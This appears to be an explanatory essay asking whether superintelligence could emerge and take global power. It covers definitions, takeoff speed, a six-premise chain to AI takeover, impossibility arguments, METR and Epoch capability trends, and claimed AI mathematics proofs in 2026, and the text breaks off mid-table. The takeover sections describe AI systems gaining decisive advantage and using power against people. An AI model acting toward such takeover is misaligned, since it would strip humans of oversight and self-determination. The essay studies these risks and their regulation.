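# Could Superintelligence Emerge and Gain Global Power? The Preconditions, the Likelihood and the Case for Regulation

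## What superintelligence and global consequence mean

Superintelligence means an AI system, or a group of systems, that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every domain that matters. Nobody has built one, but some well-funded people are trying. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start a company with no other goal, and Meta opened a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Whether anyone could succeed is a separate question from whether the result could then shape or control events across the world. People often confuse the two, partly because the terms are vague.

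### From a radio talk to an election issue

The idea is almost as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for a BBC radio programme, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote that he expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied most of the vocabulary and argued that such a system would be very hard to control. The Economist's reviewer thought the implications deserved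 hard thinking, even though the prospect of building such a system seemed remote.

Eleven years later, superintelligence had become a political issue. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures, including Nobel laureates, signed a call to ban its development. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described bills to do so in the United States and the United Kingdom. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. That group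 includes both people who fear losing control of AI and people who object to a data centre nearby, so the poll is weak evidence of concern about superintelligence. By early December, three serious bills on the most capable AI models were under consideration, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, note that all three would give the government power to block dangerous models.

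The meaning of "superintelligence" has loosened over time. The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026) reported that President Trump announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he was renaming AI "superintelligence". That usage covers the chatbots people already have on their phones, so the older, stricter sense is the useful one for asking whether superintelligence could emerge.

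### Superintelligence, AGI and takeoff

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It must outperform humans by a wide margin ("greatly") and across nearly every domain ("virtually all"), and most borderline cases fail one of these tests.

He also distinguished three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarises:

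- A **speed superintelligence** does what a human mind can do, only much faster.
- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation.
- A **quality superintelligence** can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

The guide compares the forms of superintelligence to ways a baker could improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Each form suits different tasks, but Bostrom thought any of them could eventually build the others, so the choice of form matters less in the long run than at the start.

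Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower milestone than superintelligence. Unless otherwise stated, it means AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) credits Shane Legg with coining the term in 2001, unaware that a writer named Gubrud had already used it. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how capable an AI must be to qualify. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and splits the comparison into ten abilities worth 10% each. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) requires an AI to do, without help or oversight, everything that even the most capable people can do.

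These definitions differ widely. A forecast of AGI "by 2030" could mean a system that matches a competent office worker or one that matches Nobel laureates across many fields, so two forecasters can agree about the technology and still give different years. The ten-part test also shows how uneven a system's abilities can be. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that has since been overtaken, full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories, for a total of 57%.

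Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and the debate about it is usually over speed. Bostrom called it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) rejects this distinction. It argues that people are not general intelligences, because they have only some of the abilities a truly general system would have. Such a system could already be superintelligent in all three of Bostrom's forms, so the paper concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing and takeoff is fast by definition. The argument has some merit, and Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. But we can't use a definition to work out how many months would separate a machine that matches a median worker from one that outperforms whole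 research fields, and those months are the time governments would have to respond.

### How current systems are made

Developers build today's leading models in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network (a program with a vast number of adjustable values) to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, changing the values slightly after each error. This gives the model broad knowledge and fluent language. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training strengthens whatever produced high scores. The scores may come from human judgements (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring but do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, so a model can end up misaligned, meaning that it pursues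 goals its developers or users did not intend.

An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It receives a goal, takes an action such as running a command or sending a message, gets the result, and takes the next action, often with no person approving each step. A finished model is a file, so anyone with the file and enough compute (processing power) can run a thousand copies.

### Three hard cases

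Stockfish beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, so it is superhuman without being a superintelligence. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a table of AI levels from earlier work, in which Stockfish sits in the top row for performance and the narrow column for breadth. Genewein and colleagues also exclude AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because they are narrow. But *Human ≠ AGI* observes that an AI system could be dangerous if it surpassed people in only a few strategic domains. A system that was superhuman at breaking into computers but mediocre in other domains would fail Bostrom's definition and might still matter enormously.

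A large company, such as an aircraft manufacturer, can design airliners that no individual could, but it is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. His collective form has to vastly outperform any current cognitive system, including existing companies. Companies are also slow relative to their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop: an employee can react at once, but only at the speed of one person, and the organisation's own intelligence went into procedures it set up months or years earlier. Genewein and colleagues use a large organisation as their benchmark, which is a much higher bar than the best individual humans. Their superintelligence must reliably beat a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the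 time.

**A million copies of a human-level researcher** might together be superintelligent, although no single copy is. Working at human speed, they would put in a million researcher-years each year, while 50,000 experts would put in half a million over ten years. Measured by labour alone, the copies meet even the DeepMind standard, including its time limit.

Raw labour is a poor guide, though, because a collective needs work that splits into parallel parts, and its members spend time communicating. In the reading guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once find it only slightly sooner than one. One commenter on the guide claimed, from unpublished counts, that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000; others replied that earlier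 scientists had taken the easy discoveries. Copies of an AI system would have some advantages over a million scientists, since they can share memories directly and start or stop as needed, but they might also share blind spots.

A million AI researchers running at human speed would probably be superhuman at research that divides well, but superintelligence requires superhuman ability in nearly every domain. If each copy were better than the top human expert and ran at 100 times human speed, the system would clearly qualify, and *Keep the Future Human* treats that as the minimum for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues stress that even such a system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because physical and mathematical limits apply to any intelligence.

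### Three grades of global consequence

"AI will change the world" can mean that accountants use different software or that human government ends. Three grades keep these apart.

**Wide influence**, the weakest of these, means that AI changes economies and institutions everywhere while people stay in charge. This could happen without any further breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Abilities that only the largest laboratories can now afford would become cheap and widely available. Extending recent trends for a decade is a strong assumption, and Genewein and colleagues concede that more useful systems may need far more compute per task. But the conclusion would hold even if costs fell much more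 slowly. If they only halved each year, the same job would still be about a thousand times cheaper after ten years.

**Decisive strategic advantage** is a lead in capability large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The holder could be an AI system, or a government or company with obedient AI systems. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the circumstances, since one sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing now. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction. A holder has to be safe from every existing and future attack. An AI system that released a plague and did not survive the aftermath would have caused a catastrophe without holding such an advantage.

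**Takeover** is the strongest grade. Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, defined it in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) described it as AI overpowering governments and calling the shots "in a domain" that humans used to control, which could mean something much smaller.

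Christiano's definition covers the loss of human self-determination even if no one dies. He counts that loss as a disaster by itself, though he thinks many deaths reasonably likely. The definition also covers a takeover in which many AI systems jointly end up in control but none can dominate the others, so there is no single holder of a decisive strategic advantage. Conversely, a state that used AI to subdue every rival would hold that advantage, but this would not be an AI takeover because its leaders would still be human.

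### The chain of premises

The argument from AI progress to takeover has six premises. Some are preconditions, which must hold for takeover to occur, and others are enabling conditions, which only make it easier or quicker.

| Premise | Wide influence | Decisive strategic advantage | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI far more capable than people is possible | Not needed | Needed, unless a lead in a few strategic fields is enough | Needed, with the same exception |
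| 2. Current methods approach it | Not needed | Needed for an early date | Needed for an early date |
| 3. AI can speed up its own development | Not needed | Enabling: it widens a lead | Enabling: it leaves people less time to respond |
| 4. Chips, power, money and the decision to build are in place | A weak form: existing AI gets cheaper and people adopt it | Needed | Needed |
| 5. Capability turns into power | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
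| 6. The holder uses that power against people | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, with AI systems as the holder |

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* lays out Bostrom's argument in a similar way, as numbered premises, and says that the sixth and seventh, which connect the theory to practical action, hardly appear in his book.

A person can reject this chain of premises at almost any point without contradiction. Someone might accept that intelligence can exceed the human level and still expect today's methods to stall. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at human level is unlikely, but allow that the current approach may hit its limits by the end of the decade. Someone else might expect superintelligence soon but doubt premise 5, because even a brilliant system needs factories, patients for its drug trials, and people willing to hand over money and passwords. A third person might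 accept the first five premises and believe that developers can keep such systems obedient. This rules out an AI takeover but leaves open who gives the orders. Christiano accepts the whole chain. He devotes separate lectures to why AI systems might try to take over and why they might succeed, since evidence for one does little to support the other.

A person who finds every premise likely can consistently think takeover unlikely, because the probabilities multiply. If someone gives each premise except the third, which is only an enabling condition, an 80% chance assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. This calculation is misleading if it treats the premises as unrelated, since a system capable enough to satisfy the first would make the fifth more plausible. It is also misleading if it leaves out other routes to takeover, such as a narrow system that excels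 only at a few dangerous things.

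## Whether machines could far exceed human intelligence

The first premise is that AI far more capable than people is possible. This could be true even if nobody builds such a system for centuries. The philosopher David Chalmers gave what is probably still the clearest defence of this premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued first that machines can reach human level and then, separately, that they can go beyond it.

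### Two arguments that human level is possible

Chalmers calls the first one the emulation argument. It has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts follow physical laws.
2. People will be able to emulate that machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.
3. An emulation of this kind would be an AI of human level.

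Every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense. Someone who denies the first premise would have to claim that a non-physical process affects what neurons do and that no engineer could copy it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some views on which consciousness is non-physical, but he finds little evidence for such a process. The second premise is the most demanding. He supports it with the claim that computers can simulate microscopic physics to any desired accuracy, and he allows centuries for the work. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. This sets aside the objection, which he credits to John Searle and Ned Block, that a perfect imitation of a person might have no mind. Even an emulation with no inner life would change physics if it wrote better physics papers than any physicist.

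The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and probably much faster. But intelligence like ours may have required an extremely improbable run of events. We would see that evolution had succeeded on our planet however unlikely that was, because only planets where it succeeded have intelligent observers. Its success on Earth is therefore poor evidence that the search was easy, though it is much better evidence that such intelligence can exist. Engineers also have working brains to study, so they don't need to repeat the whole search.

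### From human level to far above it

Neither argument is enough by itself to show that machines could become superintelligent. Chalmers points out that having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but doing it more carefully does not produce geniuses. Similarly, past some point, making an emulation of an average person's brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent. He therefore relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning and artificial evolution probably qualify, since developers can refine the algorithm and run it for longer.

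Hardware could also help machines exceed human intelligence. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Bostrom's comparison of neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a modern processor, which runs ten million times faster, at about 2 billion cycles a second. *Superintelligence 5* adds that signals travel about two million times faster between digital components than between neurons, and that a computer can be larger than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull. Copying may matter as much as any of these advantages, because a new copy of an AI system starts with everything the original had learned, while a child starts with almost no knowledge and needs about two decades to learn what an adult knows.

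The ten-million figure is a misleading measure of thinking speed, though. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that one tick of the clock does not correspond to any useful step of computation. On the A100, a chip for AI work, reading from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, considers a more cautious case in which one neural step takes a thousand transistor operations. If a transistor performs a billion operations a second and a neuron fires a hundred times a second, the transistor is still 10,000 times faster, enough to fit a year of thought into 53 minutes. This factor still compares individual components rather than whole minds. The brain runs billions of neurons at once, so a machine with too few parallel parts would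 lose much of the advantage.

Speed and copying alone would produce only a weak form of superintelligence. A thousand very fast copies of a competent engineer might never have an idea that a better engineer would have in an afternoon. For roughly this reason, Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence.

The stronger form requires better thinking, for which the evidence is less direct. The passage that AI Impacts reproduces compares humans with other apes, whose brains differ from ours in fairly minor ways, in size and wiring, but whose achievements differ enormously. Chalmers makes a similar point about the difference between Turing and an average person. Both comparisons show that small differences between minds can have large effects, but they don't show that a mind could surpass the best human ones.

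The better reason to expect that machines could far exceed human intelligence is that many human limits look like accidents of biology. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, notes in passing that human working memory is so small that people often need pen and paper to carry out an algorithm, a limit that no law of physics requires. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the upper limit of possible intelligence. An opponent could answer that humans are at a local peak, where better minds are possible but can't be reached by gradual improvement. Chalmers thinks this unlikely because minds can vary in so many ways, and because a designer, unlike evolution, can jump to a distant design without passing through worse ones.

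That makes machines well above the human level very plausible, but no one knows how far above they could be, so the threshold for superintelligence matters. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence should be at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. This is a much higher bar than Bostrom's, and the arguments here support it less well.

### Whether intelligence is one thing

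François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejected the idea of a ladder of intelligence in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argues that intelligence is situational, so there is no such thing as general intelligence. He adds that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that the environment is currently the bottleneck. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a related distinction between an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne", the ability to solve problems with tools and other artefacts. This clearly has some merit, since people today can do far more than people could 10,000 years ago, with much the same brains.

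Chalmers had already tried to avoid relying on a single scale of intelligence. His revised argument needs only a specific capacity, such as programming, that a system can use to build systems with more of it, and a link between that capacity and others people care about. If the links are weak, a system could become much better at programming while its judgement about people stays ordinary. He regards their strength as an open question. Dropping the single scale therefore makes uneven abilities more likely, but it does not limit how far any one ability could improve.

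Intelligence depends on the brain as well as the environment, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home full of books does not learn algebra. AI systems can also use human culture, because developers train them on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds to Chollet's complaint that believers treat intelligence as a superpower conferring almost supernatural control over the environment. It argues that, from a chimpanzee's perspective, this describes a human fairly well. Chollet could object that this control comes from human civilisation, and that a lone human in a forest has far less of it. That's fair, but it bears mainly on premise 5, whether capability turns into power.

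Chollet also appealed to the No Free Lunch theorem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected on his blog, calling the theorem trivial. It implies that no method beats brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem, but real problems are not random. If the theorem ruled out machines being generally more intelligent than people, it would also rule out people being generally more intelligent than mice.

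### Whether anyone can model a mind

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the much bolder claim, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is mathematically impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. A human being in a natural and social environment is a complex system whose behaviour depends on context and whose range of possible states keeps changing. They hold that nobody can construct an adequate model of such a system, so no computer can reproduce what it does.

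The central technical concept is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history matches the average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Across many players, average wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But an individual's long-run growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.949, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners raise the average wealth to about 130 times the stake, while the typical player has lost more than 99%.

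Machine learning relies on future data resembling the training data. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life never meets this condition, so a good test score guarantees nothing about later performance. They are right, but people have no such guarantee either. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that humans also face a complex world with partial models and get by imperfectly, and that an AI system only has to do the same. He also separates two meanings of "cannot". Landgrebe and Smith give reasons to think that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully. They need the stronger claim that no method could ever exist, but they support it with the opinions of eminent physicists rather than a proof.

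Their answer to the emulation argument has three parts:

- The principle that a computer can simulate any physical system is a conjecture.
- Simulating a brain would require the governing equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure.
- Even an exact simulation would follow only one course of events, so it would not be a general model for predicting an open environment.

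The first two points give some reason to doubt that a particular brain could be copied particle by particle, but little reason to doubt that something could be built that behaves intelligently, which Rapaport notes is what AI researchers mostly want. The third seems mistaken as an objection to machine intelligence, because a human life also follows one course of events, and an exact simulation of a physicist would do physics.

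Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. They therefore disagree with Chalmers about whether people can obtain a good enough model of the brain. Evolution poses a difficulty for their view because it produced brains without such a model.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a computer's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the weather. The comparison works less well for thinking, because a simulated storm produces no rain, while a computer that composes in the style of Bach does write music, as Rapaport (2022) observes in *Will AI Succeed?*.

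### A claimed proof that learning is infeasible

Iris van Rooij and colleagues came closer to a real impossibility proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people did in various situations and can use any learning method she likes. She has to find a program of limited length that picks a human-like response somewhat more often than chance would. They claim that this task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays feasible as the problems grow. If so, creating human-like AI from data would be infeasible in practice, even though it is possible in principle.

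The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples of inputs and outputs and must decide whether some short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Anyone with a machine that could learn from any data could solve the puzzle by running the machine on the samples and checking whether the resulting program does better than guessing. Theorists have shown that the puzzle is intractable, so no efficient machine of that kind should exist.

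Guerzhoy traces the mistake to the phrase "any data". The samples in the puzzle can come from an arbitrary source, provided a computer can generate them efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured (people's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess), so a learner could succeed on it and still fail on the puzzle. Guerzhoy points out that the mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The proof would then establish that learning to classify those photographs is infeasible, although software has done so since 2012. It would also establish that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

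It remains true that some sources of data are unlearnable, such as one that scrambles its outputs with a cryptographic function, but computer scientists already knew that. A summary of a talk by van Rooij on Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, states the theorem with the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is a large condition, because learning methods that work well have assumptions built in. Image-recognition networks, for example, have a structure that suits natural photographs.

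Guerzhoy (2026) does not claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable, but adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If no physical process can feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, then either such creatures exist on Earth through an extremely unlikely accident, or P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers have no efficient solution, is false. This argument only counters claims that every route to human-level language is infeasible. Evolution did not learn from a record of human behaviour, so the argument might not refute a repaired version of van Rooij's narrower theorem.

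### Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent formal system can express arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can list its axioms, some true arithmetical statements are unprovable in it. J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later Roger Penrose, concluded from this that minds are not computers. According to a sympathetic account in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), the core of their reasoning is that for any such system, a human can find an unprovable statement and recognise it as true, while a machine bound by the system cannot.

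However, the human has to know that the system is consistent to recognise the statement as true, and no mathematician knows that about the whole of their own reasoning. Turing made a simpler reply before Lucas wrote. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes him as saying that the argument depends on a machine that never makes errors, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence". Chalmers adds that even if Penrose is right, the brain is still a physical mechanism that uses unusual quantum processes, and engineers could in principle build an artificial device that uses them too, though it would not be an ordinary computer.

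Rapaport argues that only a mathematical proof could show that thinking is beyond computation, as Turing proved that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. He finds no generally accepted proof of this kind, but admits that cognition may be too vague a concept for one to be possible. The lack of a proof is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that thinking can be computed, and the case for that possibility has to rest mostly on evidence from brains and evolution.

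### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Some limits apply to both people and machines. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists many, including undecidable problems and physical limits on inference. Two of the most relevant in practice are chaos and computational hardness.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error ε doubles every *d* days, it reaches an unacceptable size Δ after *d* × log₂(Δ/ε) days. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days, and a million times more precisely by about 40. This growth implies only that each forecast becomes unreliable after a time. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith's book as making the stronger claim that an approximate model of a complex system must fail because its results "deviate exponentially from reality".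 But a pilot can fly through turbulence without a long forecast by repeatedly measuring and correcting, and a system that did this faster would probably fly better.

Computational hardness follows a similar pattern. If solving a problem means checking every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that this hardness is a more reliable guide to what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence. Hardness is a good guide to the worst cases, but many cases of a hard problem are easy, and a good answer is often nearly as useful as the best one. For example, the chess program Stockfish beats every human even though nobody has worked out perfect play.

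Neither limit depends on anything about humans, so it would be a strange coincidence if either one stopped machines at our level. People are probably much further below the limits on some tasks than on others. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a superintelligence might do no better than historical averages at predicting whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year. It might still design a much better aircraft engine than any existing company could.

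## How close current AI systems are

Machines far more capable than people seem possible, but today's training methods might stall long before producing them. Such machines would need several abilities, some more important than others.

| Ability | Role | How testers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Precondition, since superintelligence covers nearly every domain | Scores pooled from many tests; workers' ratings of job tasks |
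| Work over long periods | Precondition | Length of task, in human working time |
| Reliability | Precondition, unless something else catches the mistakes | The same tasks at a stricter success rate |
| Original research | Precondition | Open problems in mathematics; experts' ratings of research |
| Learning from experience after training | Probably only enabling, since developers can put the lessons into the next model | Memory tests |
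| Skill in the physical world | Probably only enabling, if people will do the hands-on work | Trials with robots |

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures their ability in human working time. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Task length is the time people need, so a model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes. One of the longer tasks, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write software that matches payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. Experts need nearly 24 hours for it.

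The horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts it at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. It rose to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

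The most recent estimates are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. As Lee explains, METR needs some tasks that a model fails in order to set an upper bound on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, and METR said estimates above that were unreliable with the tasks it had. The choice of tasks also affects estimates for less capable models. When METR enlarged its set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

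Succeeding half the time is also a low bar. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released two months earlier, has a horizon of about 5.9 hours at 50% and 66 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.6's horizon was therefore about twice as long as GPT-5.2's at 50% success, but only slightly longer at 80%.

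Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that nobody has data for 95% or 99% success. METR's curve allows a rough estimate. The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where p is the chance of success, t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. The two figures for Opus 4.6 imply that k is about 0.59, which puts 95% success at a task length of about five minutes. A few faulty short tasks would lower this estimate a lot. Still, the tasks that Opus 4.6 can do dependably are clearly much shorter than its 12-hour horizon.

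Some doublings of the time horizon may represent more progress than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the growth between GPT-4 and o1 look less impressive and the growth since then look more impressive.

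In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that software can score every task, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that mistakes rarely have severe consequences. These are good reasons not to read the horizon as the length of office job that an AI could take over, but weaker reasons to doubt the trend, since the tasks were about as artificial in 2023 as in early 2026.

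### Whether progress has sped up

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that people can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Examiners use similar statistics to compare pupils who sat different papers. For a similar index of mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

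The scale is arbitrary. It puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. A higher score means a more capable model, but no score corresponds to human-level capability or superintelligence.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on every measure except WeirdML. A pair of straight lines described it best, one for older models and another for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models started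 higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the test can't show which one progress will follow.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions. Its data from before reasoning models covers only about a year, so it could have missed an acceleration. Epoch AI adds that the other measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and training can reward correct ones. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so progress within that company apparently sped up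 again.

### Mathematics from September to November 2026

The strongest evidence of original research by AI comes from mathematics. The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if this is true, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. He released a four-page note instead of a paper, along with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof.

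The proof has passed those checks. A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean's main library of mathematics certified it:

1. The statement is the library's own version of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly that statement. Lean alone would only confirm that the code proves whatever theorem stands at the top of the file.
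4. Several proof checkers, some of them by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code adds no further assumptions. For the proof to contain an error now, several unrelated programs would have to share a flaw. Formal recognition will take longer because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the proof, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

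The other results of that autumn have weaker support. Two concern the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model flowing liquids and gases. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out calm to reach infinite speed.

| Result | Who announced it | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, September | Many people find it credible, but it has no formal recognition |
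| About 700 results, including the "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis | OpenAI, October | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI says that the others could contain errors |
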